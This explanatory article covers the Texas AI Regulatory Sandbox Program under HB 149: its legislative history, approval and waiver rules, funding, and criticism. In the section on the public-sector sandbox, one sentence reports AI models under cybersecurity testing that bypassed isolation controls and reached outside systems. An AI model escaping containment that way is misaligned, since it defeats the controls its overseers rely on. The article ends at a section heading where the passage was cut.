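# The Texas AI Regulatory Sandbox Program (House Bill 149)

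## Where the program came from

The Texas AI Regulatory Sandbox Program lets approved companies and other applicants test artificial intelligence systems for up to 36 months while Texas refrains from enforcing certain state rules against them. The Texas Legislature created the program in 2025 through House Bill 149 (HB 149), the Texas Responsible Artificial Intelligence Governance Act (TRAIGA), which took effect on 1 January 2026. The Texas Department of Information Resources (DIR), the state's technology agency, is responsible for building the program.

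As of late August 2026, there was no public sign of an open application process or an approved participant. DIR must consult the Texas Artificial Intelligence Council, an advisory body, about the program, but the council had no members yet. Tony Sauerhoff, DIR's executive director, had told the agency's board that appointments were still pending, according to GovTech's *DIR Begins AI Sandbox Work With Six State Agencies*. The six agencies in that headline are working in a different Texas sandbox, which Senate Bill 1964 set up for government bodies.

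### What a regulatory sandbox is

A regulatory sandbox lets approved firms test a product for a limited time under supervision, with some rules waived. The idea comes from financial regulation, where Britain's Financial Conduct Authority opened the first prominent sandbox in 2016.

Licensing law probably gives the clearest reason for wanting a regulatory sandbox. When a state reserves a task for licensed professionals, its lawmakers write the rule with people in mind, so a company whose software performs the task may have no licence to apply for. The company can stay out of the state, break the law, or wait for the legislature to change it. In Texas the wait can be long, since the Legislature meets in regular session only every other year. A sandbox gives the company the option of selling or testing the product on a small scale while the regulator watches.

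In return, a supervised test gives lawmakers some evidence of what would happen without a rule, which they usually have to guess, while exposing few customers to risk. Texas wrote this exchange into the statute by requiring DIR's annual report to the Legislature to include recommended changes to laws or regulations. How much lawmakers can learn depends on how many firms join, and firms that volunteer for supervision may not be typical of their industry.

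### From a select committee to House Bill 1709

On 2 April 2024, Dade Phelan, then Speaker of the Texas House, formed the House Select Committee on Artificial Intelligence and Emerging Technologies and gave it about six weeks to produce a first report. Representative Giovanni Capriglione chaired the five-member committee. Phelan asked the members to examine how private companies and public bodies used AI and to recommend legislation.

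Accounts of TRAIGA's history credit the Texas House Select Committee on Artificial Intelligence and Emerging Technologies with recommending a sandbox. They may well be right, but the committee's first report, *Interim Report to the Eighty-Ninth Texas Legislature* (2024), is not enough to confirm it. The report summarizes testimony from a single hearing on 29 April. Its recommendations came from the witnesses, and the members wrote that including a recommendation did not mean endorsing it. They expected to hold more hearings and write more reports.

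Capriglione is the firmer link, since he went on to write both of the bills that included a sandbox. The Texas House Committee on Delivery of Government Efficiency, which later handled HB 149, also drew on the select committee's work. Its *Bill Analysis* begins the case for the bill with the select committee's view that Texas had an opportunity to set standards for responsible AI. It then cites testimony, given to both committees, that unchecked AI systems may compromise private data, perpetuate bias or make mistaken decisions that hurt consumers. These points support having rules, while the sandbox served the bill's other aim of encouraging the technology.

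Capriglione filed the first bill, House Bill 1709 (HB 1709), on 23 December 2024. It mainly concerned "high-risk" AI systems, a category already used in the European Union's AI Act and a Colorado law, where it covers software that influences important decisions about people, such as hiring or lending. Companies that built or used such systems in Texas would have had to assess the systems' impact and tell consumers when they were dealing with AI. The bill's text, available as *Texas Responsible AI Governance Act* in AGORA, an online archive of AI laws, excludes a long list of systems from the category, including spreadsheets, spell-checkers and spam filters. It also excludes chatbots that only answer questions or make referrals, provided their terms of use forbid discriminatory or harmful content.

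HB 1709 also included a sandbox. The bill's heavy duties would have been hardest on firms still finding out whether their products worked, and a temporary exemption would have given them some relief. Industry groups still objected that the duties were too burdensome, and the bill did not advance.

### How House Bill 149 changed the sandbox

Capriglione tried again on 14 March 2025 with HB 149, which had the same title and far fewer duties for private companies. Digital Policy Alert correctly reported, in *Texas Responsible Artificial Intelligence Governance Act was reintroduced to State House*, that the new bill dropped the testing obligations for high-risk systems. Its statement that the bill introduced a sandbox instead is a little misleading, because the sandbox was one of the parts kept from HB 1709.

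Lawmakers kept removing provisions through the spring. As filed, HB 149 still gave consumers a right to appeal an AI decision that harmed their health, welfare, safety or fundamental rights, and to have the decision explained. The House committee removed that right, along with a ban on AI systems that intentionally use deceptive trade practices. The committee kept a ban on using AI to discriminate by political viewpoint, aimed largely at social media moderation, but the final act does not include it.

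The sandbox clauses, by contrast, became more definite. The table compares three versions. In the last column, an "applicable agency" is the state regulator that DIR determines would oversee a participant if it were not in the program.

| | As introduced | House committee substitute | As enacted |
|---|---|---|---|
| Entry | Applicants apply to the council | DIR must approve | DIR and any applicable agency must approve |
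| Legal relief | Exemptions from parts of the bill itself | No state charges or punitive action over waived laws | Same as the substitute |
| Prohibited uses of AI | Still apply to participants, though a second clause muddies this | Never waivable | Never waivable |
| Council's part in the program | Coordinates with DIR and monitors | DIR consults it; it monitors | DIR consults it; it receives DIR's reports |
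| Council's size | 10, two of them nonvoting legislators | 10, two of them nonvoting legislators | 7 members of the public |
| Keeper of trade secrets | Council | DIR | DIR |

The most important change was to the legal relief participants receive. The *Texas Responsible Artificial Intelligence Governance Act*, as Capriglione first filed it, described the sandbox as a way to test AI "without full regulatory compliance", but its provisions only exempted participants from parts of the bill's own AI chapter. No clause stopped a licensing board or any other regulator from enforcing its existing rules against a participant, so a company held back by an old licensing statute would still have had to comply with it after joining.

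The filed text was also inconsistent about the prohibited uses, such as building AI to encourage suicide. One section kept those prohibitions in force for sandbox participants. Another, in garbled wording, protected participants from "penalties or actions" for testing before and after release, with no exception for the prohibited uses. A defence lawyer could have argued that this protection covered prohibited uses too.

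The House committee fixed both problems. It barred the attorney general and state agencies from pursuing a participant for breaking a waived law during the test, and it made the bans on certain AI uses impossible to waive. The disclosure duties also became impossible to waive. In the filed bill, the exemption for sandbox development could have applied to those duties because they were outside the section on prohibited uses.

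Authority over the program also moved from the council to agencies with staff and enforcement powers. Capriglione's first version sent applications to the council. The House committee's version required approval from DIR alone, and the version that became law also requires approval from the applicable agency. This last change probably has the largest practical effect on applicants, because a company now needs the agreement of the regulator whose rules it wants to escape. That regulator may be more reluctant to agree than any other body, but it is also the most likely to know what the rule was protecting people from.

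During the same period, the council lost its duty to monitor the program. It now receives DIR's reports and recommends improvements. The council is new and separate from the AI advisory council that a 2023 law placed within DIR, which disbanded in December 2024.

Two other late changes affect the sandbox. The first broadened the definition of an AI system, and with it the range of products that could qualify for the program. Through the House committee stage, the bill covered machine learning and related technology that trains statistical models on data. The final act covers any machine-based system that infers from its inputs how to generate outputs. This is close to word for word the Organisation for Economic Co-operation and Development definition that the Texas House Select Committee on Artificial Intelligence and Emerging Technologies set out in its 2024 report. The second change added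 a clause that excuses state agencies from any duty under the act, including DIR's duty to create the sandbox, if the Legislature has not specifically appropriated money for it.

### Passage and the governor's message

HB 149 passed both chambers by wide margins. The House approved it 146 to 3 on 23 April 2025. The Senate Committee on Business and Commerce approved a rewritten version 11 to 0 on 21 May, according to the committee's print of Capriglione's *Texas Responsible Artificial Intelligence Governance Act* (2025), and the full Senate passed the bill 31 to 0 two days later. The House accepted the Senate's changes 121 to 17 on 30 May. These votes were on the whole act, so they don't measure support for the sandbox in particular.

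Governor Greg Abbott signed the bill on 22 June 2025, the enactment date listed in AGORA's *Texas Responsible AI Governance Act (2025 Update) (HB 149)* (2025). Congress was then considering a budget bill that would have stopped states from enforcing AI-related laws for ten years. States that refused would have lost substantial federal funds. In a message from the Office of the Texas Governor, Abbott described this proposal and said he was going ahead because it was "unclear what federal law may ultimately say". He added that if Congress prohibited state enforcement, he would instruct the state's executive agencies accordingly.

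The governor signed TRAIGA while acknowledging that Texas might never enforce it. The proposed federal moratorium on enforcing state AI rules would have blocked the act's prohibitions and penalties, but it arguably threatened the sandbox least, because the sandbox works by suspending enforcement. The United States Senate voted in July 2025 to remove the moratorium from the budget bill, and TRAIGA took effect on schedule.

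### The rest of TRAIGA

The *Texas Responsible Artificial Intelligence Governance Act* (TRAIGA) contains prohibitions that mostly depend on intent. Nobody may develop or deploy an AI system with the intent to encourage self-harm, violence or crime, or to discriminate unlawfully against a protected class. Worse effects on one group do not by themselves prove intent to discriminate. The act also prohibits systems whose sole purpose is to impair constitutional rights or to produce child sexual abuse material or unlawful sexual deepfakes, and chatbots intended to simulate sexual conduct while posing as a child. Government bodies face extra limits on social scoring and on identifying people from biometric data, and must tell consumers when they are interacting with an AI system. Health care providers must tell patients when they use one in treatment. The attorney general enforces the act, and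 private citizens cannot sue under it. Before going to court, the attorney general must give written notice and wait 60 days. Anyone who fixes the violation and documents the fix in that time avoids the case. Otherwise, the penalties are $10,000 to $12,000 for each violation a court considers curable, $80,000 to $200,000 for each one it considers uncurable, and $2,000 to $40,000 for each day a violation continues. If a court has found a violation and the attorney general recommends further sanctions, a state agency may impose them on its own licence holders, including a penalty of up to $100,000.

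A company that joins the sandbox gets almost no relief from TRAIGA itself. The prohibitions and disclosure duties make up Subchapter B of Chapter 552, which can never be waived. A company that is still building its system also has little need for protection from TRAIGA's fines, because the attorney general cannot seek a civil penalty over a system that nobody has deployed, whether or not its developer is in the program. The relief therefore has to come from other Texas law. The Texas Legislature indicated that it expected some to come from licensing and registration requirements when it defined the program as one that lets a person test an AI system "without being licensed or registered under the laws of this state".

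## How the sandbox works

The Texas Legislature's *Artificial Intelligence Regulatory Sandbox Program* (2025), Chapter 553 of the Business and Commerce Code, has eight short sections. They cover who must approve a test, how long it may last and what the company must report. They do not explain how Texas decides which rules a company may ignore, although the program depends on that decision.

### Applying and getting approval

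Any "person" may apply, a term that in Texas law includes companies and other organizations. An applicant does not need an office in Texas. Under Section 551.002, TRAIGA applies to anyone who does business in the state, makes a product that Texans use, or develops or deploys an AI system there. The program is for "innovative" AI systems, but the Legislature did not define the word.

Section 553.052 requires DIR to adopt an application form by rule. The form must ask for:

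- a detailed description of the AI system and its intended use
- a "benefit assessment" that covers possible effects on consumers, privacy and public safety
- a plan for limiting any harm that occurs during the test
- proof that the applicant complies with any applicable federal AI laws and regulations

Applicants must show that they comply with federal AI laws, but few federal laws deal specifically with AI, so many applicants may have little to prove. Federal drug, lending and privacy laws would still apply to the test, but it is unclear whether applicants must show in their applications that they comply with them.

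More surprisingly, the form does not have to ask which rules the applicant wants waived. The program would be hard to run without that information, but DIR could presumably add the question, since the Legislature set only the form's minimum contents.

The applicant then needs approval from DIR and from "any applicable agency". DIR decides which agencies those are, and each of them can veto the application. A product that two licensing agencies would regulate therefore needs three approvals. If no agency would regulate the product, DIR's approval is enough, but the maker probably has little reason to apply.

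### What the protection covers

Under Section 553.051, the attorney general may not file or pursue charges against a participant for violating a waived rule during the testing period. State agencies may not take punitive action over such a violation, such as fining the participant or revoking a licence it already holds. This protection still applies after the test ends, but agencies can act on violations from before or after the test.

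Agencies can probably still inspect a participant or ask it for documents, because the ban covers only "punitive" action. An order to stop a dangerous practice is harder to classify. The agency could argue that it was protecting the public and not punishing anyone.

Sandbox participants must still obey TRAIGA's own prohibitions and every other state rule that Texas has not waived. For example, if a company has a waiver from one licensing requirement, the attorney general can still sue it for breaking the state's consumer privacy law. Some summaries make the protection sound broader. *Texas Just Created A New Model for State AI Regulation* (Ferraro and Saber, 2025) says that the attorney general and state agencies cannot pursue participants, and gives only TRAIGA's prohibitions as the exception.

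### Rules that stay in force

Section 553.051(e) bars any waiver of the core duties and prohibitions in Subchapter B, which may extend further than TRAIGA itself. Section 552.054, part of Subchapter B, makes any violation of Section 503.001, the state's older biometric privacy law, a violation of TRAIGA too. That older law requires companies to inform people and get their consent before capturing fingerprints, voiceprints or face scans for a commercial purpose.

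A company testing an assistant that identifies callers by voice would therefore probably have to follow the biometric law, even if every agency involved were willing to waive it. The company could counter that the rest of Section 552.054 concerns government bodies. Most developers will not need this argument, because the same act exempts AI training from the biometric law unless the system is meant to identify particular people.

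Federal law also still applies to participants, because a state cannot waive it. Nothing in Chapter 553 stops federal regulators from enforcing it against them.

Ferraro and Saber call the program "only a shallow safe harbor" because the core prohibitions still apply. That is a fair description of the relief from TRAIGA.

The relief could be much greater under licensing law. If a product performs a task that Texas reserves for licensed people, the company may need a waiver to operate in the state at all. Section 553.051 lists sectors including health care, finance and education, where licensing is common. A company selling a writing assistant, which needs no licence, would gain almost nothing from joining the sandbox.

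Banks would need to choose their waivers carefully. Section 552.056 treats a federally insured bank as complying with TRAIGA's discrimination ban if it follows all federal and state banking laws. A bank that stopped following a waived state rule might no longer be treated as complying, although it would not necessarily be violating the ban.

### How long a test can last

Section 553.053 allows a company to test its AI system for up to 36 months. DIR may extend the test for "good cause", which the Legislature did not define, and the section does not limit the length or number of extensions. DIR can apparently grant an extension alone, even though the company needed the applicable agency's approval to start.

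House Bill 149 has no provision for what happens when the test ends. The company must then comply with the original rule or stop, unless the law has changed. A full 36-month test always includes at least one complete regular legislative session, so lawmakers would have a chance to change the rule permanently.

The chapter is inconsistent about whether a test can involve real customers. Section 553.051 lists one purpose as allowing research, training, testing "or other pre-deployment activities", which suggests work done before a product reaches the public. However, Section 553.053 lets participants "test and deploy" their systems.

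The inconsistency goes back to the bill that Capriglione first filed. It let participants "test and deploy" for 36 months, but a separate clause exempted their pre-deployment work from most of the bill's AI chapter. The Texas House Committee on Delivery of Government Efficiency removed that exemption and made pre-deployment work one of the program's purposes.

Participants can probably deploy their systems to customers. Section 553.051 gives them "limited access to the market", and Section 553.102 requires them to report feedback from consumers who use the system. Neither provision would make much sense if participants could not have customers. The program therefore probably permits pre-deployment work without limiting participants to it.

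The distinction still affects a participant's legal risk, because a company that moves from laboratory testing to real customers loses TRAIGA's protection from civil penalties for undeployed systems. The filed bill defined "deploy" as "to put into effect or commercialize", but the final act does not define it, so it is unclear whether a free trial with 50 volunteers would count as deployment.

### Supervision during the test

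Section 553.102 requires each participant to send DIR a quarterly report. The report must include measures of the system's performance, an update on how the system reduces risks, and feedback from consumers and other affected people who are using it. The Legislature did not specify the performance measures, so companies may be able to choose their own unless DIR sets some. The feedback requirement could also miss people who are affected by a system but don't use it, such as job applicants whose applications an employer screens with AI.

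DIR must keep intellectual property, trade secrets and "other sensitive information" confidential. The chapter does not expressly give other agencies a right to see the quarterly reports, but Section 553.101 requires DIR to coordinate with the applicable agencies in overseeing participants, which would be difficult without sharing at least some of what the reports contain. The Senate added Section 553.054, which requires DIR to coordinate the sandbox with its work under other AI laws, including by sharing information and staff.

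The Texas AI Council or an applicable agency may recommend that DIR remove a participant only if it finds that the participant's AI system poses an undue risk to public safety or welfare, violates federal law, or violates a state law that Texas has not waived. Because these grounds all concern the AI system, a company that stops filing its quarterly reports does not clearly meet any of them, unless DIR treats the missing reports as a violation of state law by the system.

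Section 553.103 requires DIR to submit an annual report to the Legislature that gives the number of participants, describes the overall performance and impact of the systems they tested, and recommends changes to the law. The confidentiality rule could make these reports vague, especially in the early years. If the program had only one or two participants, even a summary of overall performance could reveal a good deal about one company's product.

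### The Texas AI Council

Chapter 554 of the same code, *Texas Artificial Intelligence Council*, gives the council seven members. The governor appoints three and chooses the chair, and the lieutenant governor and the speaker of the House appoint two each. Members serve staggered four-year terms and must be Texas residents with knowledge of at least one relevant field, such as AI, data privacy, risk management or public policy.

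The council is attached to DIR only administratively, although the law firm Wiley describes it as a body "under" DIR in *Texas Responsible AI Governance Act Enacted* (2025). DIR provides support services under a written agreement, but it does not appoint the members. The council may hire its own staff and set up an advisory board of outside experts.

The council's role in the sandbox is advisory. Section 554.103 prevents it from issuing binding rules or overriding a state agency, so it cannot admit or reject a company or force DIR to remove one.

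The council gained one small power over participants late in the bill's passage. In the version that the House sent to the Senate, the council could recommend removing a participant only if an applicable agency had found a problem. Under the final act, the council can make that finding itself, which could be useful if the agency that approved a test is reluctant to admit a mistake.

### A hypothetical example: renewing prescriptions

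Suppose a company has built an AI system that renews prescriptions for a common blood-pressure medicine. The patient answers questions online, and the system looks for warning signs. If it finds none, it renews the prescription without a doctor's review.

DIR would first decide which agencies would normally regulate the company. The Texas Medical Board is the most likely, because it licenses doctors and deciding whether to continue a medicine is ordinarily part of practising medicine. DIR might also include the Texas State Board of Pharmacy, since pharmacies would have to fill the renewals. If DIR included both boards, either one could block the test.

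The table shows how the main rules might apply.

| Rule | Could Texas waive it for the test? |
|---|---|
| State licence to practise medicine | Probably, if DIR and the Texas Medical Board agree |
| State rules on which prescriptions a pharmacy may fill | Probably, but the pharmacy may have to join the program too |
| TRAIGA's duty to tell patients about AI | No |
| Federal law on who may prescribe | No |
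| Federal rules on medical devices, controlled drugs and patient privacy, where they apply | No |

The company would mainly need a waiver of the Texas law against practising medicine without a licence. With that waiver, the medical board could not fine the company for breaking the law during the test. A pharmacist who filled the renewals would have less protection, because Section 553.051 covers only a "program participant". Unless the pharmacy also joined the program, the pharmacy board might discipline the pharmacist for accepting a prescription that no licensed person had issued.

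Patients should still learn that they are dealing with AI. Section 552.051 requires a health care provider that uses AI to tell the patient by the day treatment begins, or as soon as reasonably possible in an emergency. The notice must be clear and in plain language, and the provider may give it through a link to a web page.

The company could argue that it had no duty to tell patients, because the same section defines "health care services" as services that a licensed, registered or certified individual provides, and no such individual would be renewing these prescriptions. The argument is probably weak, because the duty refers to a "health care service or treatment", which is slightly different wording, and the Legislature clearly wanted Subchapter B to apply inside the sandbox. The company would also be unwise to make this argument to a medical board whose approval it needed.

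Federal law may be the larger obstacle. Under the Federal Food, Drug, and Cosmetic Act, a prescription must come from a practitioner "licensed by law" to administer the drug. A Texas waiver of the licence requirement may not count as a licence, so a prescription renewal could be legal in Texas and still break federal law. The company could have a licensed doctor authorize each renewal, but then it would have much less need for the sandbox.

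### Questions the statute leaves open

On a plain reading, Chapter 553 does not specify who grants a waiver or how, which is its most important omission. The protections apply to rules "waived under this chapter", but no section expressly gives DIR or any other agency the power to waive one. Approval of an application might automatically waive every licensing rule that would otherwise prevent the test, or each agency might have to waive its own rules one at a time. A written list of waived rules would be safer for both the company and the regulator, because both would know which rules the company could ignore.

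Texas has no list of the rules it can waive. The Senate added a description of them as laws and regulations "related to the testing", but those words appear only in a list of the program's purposes. The *Universal Regulatory Sandbox Act*, a model bill from the American Legislative Exchange Council, directs a state office to work with businesses and agencies to identify rules that the state could waive. The closest equivalent in Texas is the duty of the state's AI council to identify laws that impede AI innovation, but the council is supposed to recommend reforms to those laws and has no power to waive them.

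Waivers of statutes could also face a constitutional challenge, since the Texas Constitution allows only the Legislature to suspend laws. The state could answer that the Legislature authorized the waivers by passing Chapter 553. An agency's waiver of a regulation it wrote would probably be easier to defend.

The chapter sets no criteria for approving an application, no deadline for a decision and no appeal process. A rejected company would therefore struggle to show that DIR or another agency had made the wrong choice. The council and agencies may recommend removing a participant, which implies that DIR can do so, but the chapter gives no procedure for warning the participant or hearing its side. CIPL (2025), a data-policy think tank, advises regulators running sandboxes under the European Union's AI Act to set transparent entry and exit criteria and defined timelines, which Texas applicants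 would also need.

Chapter 553 does not mention local prosecutors, which could be a serious problem for the prescription company. Practising medicine without a licence is a crime in Texas, and county and district attorneys normally prosecute crimes. Section 553.051 restrains only the attorney general and state agencies. The company could argue that breaking a waived rule is not a crime, and the promise that participants may test "without obtaining a license" supports that argument. A prosecutor could reply that the protections refer to a "violation" of a waived law, which suggests that the conduct is still illegal and that only certain officials are barred from acting against it.

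Private lawsuits are another risk. TRAIGA does not let people sue over violations of Chapter 552, but a patient injured by a bad renewal could still bring an ordinary claim for negligence or a defective product. Nothing in Chapter 553 expressly prevents such a claim.

DIR could settle some of these questions itself. In its 20 May 2025 analysis of the bill, the Senate Research Center identified only one express grant of rulemaking power, which covers the application form. DIR could use the form to make applicants list the waivers they want. It could also publish approval criteria as guidance, since one of the program's stated purposes is to provide "clear guidelines" for testing. The Legislature would probably have to amend the chapter to protect participants reliably from local prosecutors or private lawsuits.

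## Funding, launch and uptake

DIR's duty to create the sandbox depends on funding, so it may not yet have to open the program or settle those questions. By August 2026, DIR had implemented several other AI laws, but there was no sign that it was taking applications for the sandbox.

### A duty that depends on money

Under Section 9 of HB 149, a state agency does not have to carry out a mandatory duty under the act in a fiscal year unless the Texas Legislature has "specifically appropriated" money to it for that duty in that year. Without that appropriation, the agency may still use other available money to carry out the duty.

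An agency that does not carry out the duty must use its next budget request to certify this to the Legislative Budget Board, which estimates the cost of bills for lawmakers. The agency must also estimate what the duty would cost in each year of the next two-year budget. Lawmakers can then decide whether to pay for it.

If DIR has received no specific appropriation, the law does not require it to create the program, write the application form or send the Legislature an annual report. TRAIGA's prohibitions on private companies do not depend on funding, so they apply whether or not the sandbox is open.

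The act sets no deadline for opening the sandbox, but it gave the attorney general until 1 September 2026 to put a complaint form online.

### Whether the 2026–27 budget paid for the program

Texas often funds new laws through contingency riders, budget clauses that release money only if a named bill passes. A rider for HB 149 would probably settle whether DIR has to act, but it is unconfirmed whether the 2026–27 budget includes one.

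Bonnen's *Suspending limitations on the conference committee jurisdiction for S.B. 1* (2025), a House resolution, lists late changes to the S.B. 1 budget. Its contingency riders from Section 18.34 onward include none for HB 149. However, the riders run roughly in order of bill number, and most of those for House bills apparently come before that point, so there could be an earlier rider for HB 149.

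DIR could have money for the program even without a rider. It opened the public-sector sandbox even though the bill that created it, Senate Bill 1964 (SB 1964), apparently had no rider. The same list goes straight from Senate Bill 1963 to Senate Bill 2007.

DIR may also be able to use its own income. It earns fees when other public bodies buy technology and telecommunications through it, and a rider in Bonnen's resolution lets it spend some of the unspent money on AI or cybersecurity. The rider covers year-end balances above 10 percent of fee revenue in one account and above 4 percent of revenue in another. This money could count as "other funding" under Section 9, which would allow DIR to start the program but not require it to.

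The rider requires DIR to use the surplus in place of general tax revenue. DIR needs the Legislative Budget Board's written approval before it can spend the freed-up tax revenue on similar work.

### What the program would cost

The Legislative Budget Board's *Fiscal Note, 89th Legislative Regular Session* (2025), dated 26 May, estimates that the whole act will cost about $24.9 million through August 2027. The estimate covers the version of HB 149 that became law. DIR's staff and technology for the sandbox make up about a third of the cost, and most of the rest is for the attorney general.

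| DIR's expected costs | Per year |
|---|---|
| Eight staff, before benefits | $1,072,996 |
| Security and compliance audits, and support from vendors and agencies | $1,000,000 |
| Cloud hosting and computing | $2,000,000 |
| Total | $4,072,996 |

Two of the eight employees would be AI specialists, and two would be programmers who coordinate the testing and evaluation of systems. The other four would handle compliance, contracts, program coordination and technical writing, including the annual report. None of the jobs is for a specialist in medicine, lending or any other regulated field, so DIR would presumably rely on the applicable agencies for that knowledge.

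DIR expected each AI system in the sandbox to cost between $50,000 and $400,000. At those costs, the $1 million line for audits and support would cover between two and 20 systems. The Legislative Budget Board did not forecast how many companies would join.

It also did not specify whether a system's cost would recur every year. If the cost did recur, a system tested for three years would use part of the budget each year, and few places would open for new systems.

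The $2 million for cloud services is a little surprising, because a company with a waiver could usually test its product on its own computers, and nothing in Chapter 553 requires DIR to host it. DIR may have been thinking of a sandbox in the computing sense, an isolated environment where people can run software without endangering other systems. If participants hosted their own products, the program could cost much less than the estimate.

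DIR supplied these estimates, and an agency has little reason to guess low when its estimate might become its budget. The numbers are therefore probably closer to the cost of a well-staffed program than to the minimum DIR would need to open one.

### The budget request for 2028–29

DIR has since asked for much less. Its request for the 2028–29 budget includes about $7.1 million over two years for all its AI work, according to GovTech's *DIR LAR Shows Shift From Cybersecurity Expansion to AI*. That work includes AI governance and training for the public sector, help for agencies adopting AI tools, support for AI advisory bodies and "administering AI sandbox programs". The article gives no separate figure for either sandbox.

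The whole request is smaller than the 2025 estimate for the HB 149 sandbox alone, about $8.1 million over two years. DIR also has other AI laws to pay for. The Legislative Budget Board (2025) expected House Bill 2818, which created DIR's AI division, to cost about $4.8 million a year from 2027, and SB 1964 to cost about $4 million a year from then.

The three estimates total about $25.8 million for 2028–29, more than three times what DIR requested. The estimates may overlap, since the same specialists could work under more than one law, and the SB 1964 figure may include other agencies' costs. Even so, DIR does not seem to be planning for all three laws on the scale the estimates assumed. It might intend to run a small program for companies, or to share staff and computing between the two sandboxes.

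DIR's request included no "exceptional items", which Texas agencies usually use to seek money beyond their base budgets. DIR therefore probably already had some money for AI in 2026–27, though not necessarily for the HB 149 program.

If DIR has not carried out the program because it lacked money, Section 9 requires it to certify that in this request. GovTech's article does not mention a certification, but it is short and could easily have left one out. The request itself would be much better evidence of whether DIR considers the program funded.

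The next regular budget takes effect on 1 September 2027. If DIR has to wait for that budget, a company that joined on the first day and stayed the full 36 months would not finish testing until the end of August 2030.

### What DIR had launched by August 2026

The new AI rules DIR has written since TRAIGA took effect are for government. In February 2026, its board adopted a statewide code of AI ethics and minimum standards for agencies that buy, build or use AI systems. GovTech's *DIR Advances Statewide Artificial Intelligence Governance Work*, which covers the board's 21 May meeting, describes these rules but does not mention a sandbox application form.

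Because DIR must adopt that form by rule, it would normally publish a proposal in the *Texas Register*, the state's journal of agency rules, and take public comments for at least 30 days. DIR completed this process for its February AI rules, so a missing form is probably due more to its priorities, its funding or the empty council than to any difficulty with rulemaking.

Other parts of HB 149 have moved faster than the sandbox. DIR has published a standard notice for public bodies to use when people encounter their AI systems, and Sauerhoff said it satisfies requirements in both HB 149 and SB 1964. DIR also added questions about AI to its 2026 review of state agencies' technology, and every agency took part. Both tasks cost less than running a sandbox, and DIR could do them without the council.

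On 1 June, DIR submitted its strategic plan for 2027–2031. GovTech's *DIR Plan Highlights AI, Procurement and Cloud Expansion* describes plans for AI pilot programs and a public-sector sandbox but does not mention the program for companies. The omission is only mild evidence that DIR had put the program aside, because the article summarizes a long document.

The *Agency Workforce Plan* of the Texas Department of Information Resources (DIR), an appendix to the plan, does not mention sandbox staff either, but it does suggest that DIR has room to hire some. DIR had 250 employees on 1 May 2026, and its legal limit for fiscal year 2028 is 279 full-time positions. The eight sandbox jobs would fit within that limit, although DIR would still need money for the salaries and may have other plans for the vacancies.

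The council's seats were still empty in August, more than seven months after TRAIGA took effect. DIR can't fill them, because the governor, the lieutenant governor and the speaker choose the members. A lack of money is a poor explanation for the delay, since the Legislative Budget Board assumed that existing resources would cover the council's administrative costs.

The vacancies could delay the program, because DIR must create it "in consultation with the council". DIR could still draft the application form, since the clause on the form does not mention the council. Opening the whole program without consulting the council would be riskier, because an opponent could argue in court that DIR had skipped a required step.

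### The public-sector sandbox

Texas's other AI sandbox, under SB 1964, is further along. DIR tested it internally before inviting other agencies to join. By August 2026, DIR was working with six agencies, and several more were interested. Sauerhoff said all six projects were in their early stages.

This is a sandbox in the computing sense. Sauerhoff told the board that DIR separates each environment from other systems, controls traffic and access, and can delete the environment and its data after a test. Board members had asked about security after an incident involving OpenAI and Hugging Face, in which AI models undergoing cybersecurity tests bypassed isolation controls and reached outside systems. Sauerhoff said DIR knew of no AI-related breaches of Texas's systems.

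The two programs are easy to confuse, and so are the bodies that advise DIR on AI.

| | HB 149 sandbox program | Public-sector sandbox |
|---|---|---|
| Law | HB 149 | SB 1964 |
| Who tests AI systems | Companies and other approved applicants | Government bodies |
| Main benefit | Relief from some state rules | A controlled place to try out software |
| Related advisory body | Texas AI Council | Public Sector AI Systems Advisory Board |
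| Members of that body | None as of August 2026 | In place since November 2025 |
| Known activity in August 2026 | No participant found | Early work with six agencies |

The advisory board cannot substitute for the council because HB 149 specifically names the council. GovTech describes the board as having a different role, helping to certify AI awareness courses for state and local government employees. DIR must consult the board on those courses and certify at least five. DIR had certified 57 by early May and more than 100 by August, so it could carry out an AI law fairly quickly.

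### Participants

No applicant is known to have joined the HB 149 program. The latest direct account, GovTech's report on the August board meeting, says HB 149 created the program but does not indicate that it had opened. The meeting would have been a natural place for Sauerhoff to announce any participants.

That is good evidence, though not proof, that the program had not opened by then. Because DIR has a confidentiality duty, a company could conceivably have joined without publicity, but it's hard to see how it could have done so without a public application form.

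The program's status since August is less certain. There is no known news coverage from September to early December 2026 of an application form, a council appointment or a participant, but the press can easily miss a routine rule proposal. The *Texas Register* and DIR's board papers would be better places to check for a launch. DIR's first annual report would have to give the number of participants, but no such report has been found, and HB 149 sets no date for it.

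## Criticism, replies and the comparison with Utah

The sandbox program has no known participants, so arguments about it can draw only on the text of the law and experience elsewhere. Most groups that took a position in 2025 were judging HB 149 as a whole, and few discussed the sandbox in detail.

### Who supported the bill

The clearest endorsement came from the Texas Public Policy Foundation, a conservative research institute in Austin. Its statement, *TPPF Celebrates Passage of HB 149 Out of the Texas House*, lists a "novel sandbox program" among the bill's merits, along with regulatory certainty and protection from expensive lawsuits. The foundation endorsed the whole bill and did not explain what the sandbox would add.

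David Dunmoyer, who directed the foundation's technology campaign, came closer to arguing for the sandbox. In The Texas Tribune's *Texas lawmakers push to regulate AI in government and the tech industry* (2025), he said the bill responded to companies' fear of being punished for trying to innovate. The sandbox is the part of HB 149 that best addresses that fear for companies held back by licensing law.

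Business groups were more cautious. The Texas Association of Business and TechNet, a technology trade group, testified "on" the bill at both committee hearings, meaning they took no formal position. The Texas Legislature's *Witness List* (2025) for the House hearing lists Cicero Action, a policy advocacy group, in favor and Americans for Prosperity, a free-market group, against. The Senate committee's *Witness List* (2025) shows that Americans for Prosperity had moved to neutral by the 1 May hearing. All these positions were on the whole bill, not specifically the sandbox.

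### Weak oversight

Ann Baddour, who directs the Fair Financial Services Project at the public-interest nonprofit Texas Appleseed, made the most specific criticism of the sandbox, though she did not oppose HB 149. She suggested to the Senate committee that the Texas AI Council might need "examination authority", according to a Texas Scorecard story that The Dallas Express republished. Bank examiners have this kind of power, and can go through a firm's records without waiting for a complaint. Baddour worried that bad practices "could be hard to see" until they had already hurt people.

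The final act did not give the council that power. The council can recommend removing a participant, but it has no right to collect the evidence and would depend on what DIR, the agencies or the participant chose to share. DIR would rely heavily on quarterly reports that participants write, which Chapter 553 does not expressly require anyone to check.

The best reply is that the applicable agencies already have inspectors and can probably still use them during a test. That works fairly well for a medical or banking product, where the regulator knows the field, but less well if the regulator has little experience with AI.

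Baddour was probably right about the gap, but the council may be the wrong body to fill it, since it is advisory and cannot override an agency. Requiring DIR to audit participants would be a more direct solution.

### Cost and the growth of government

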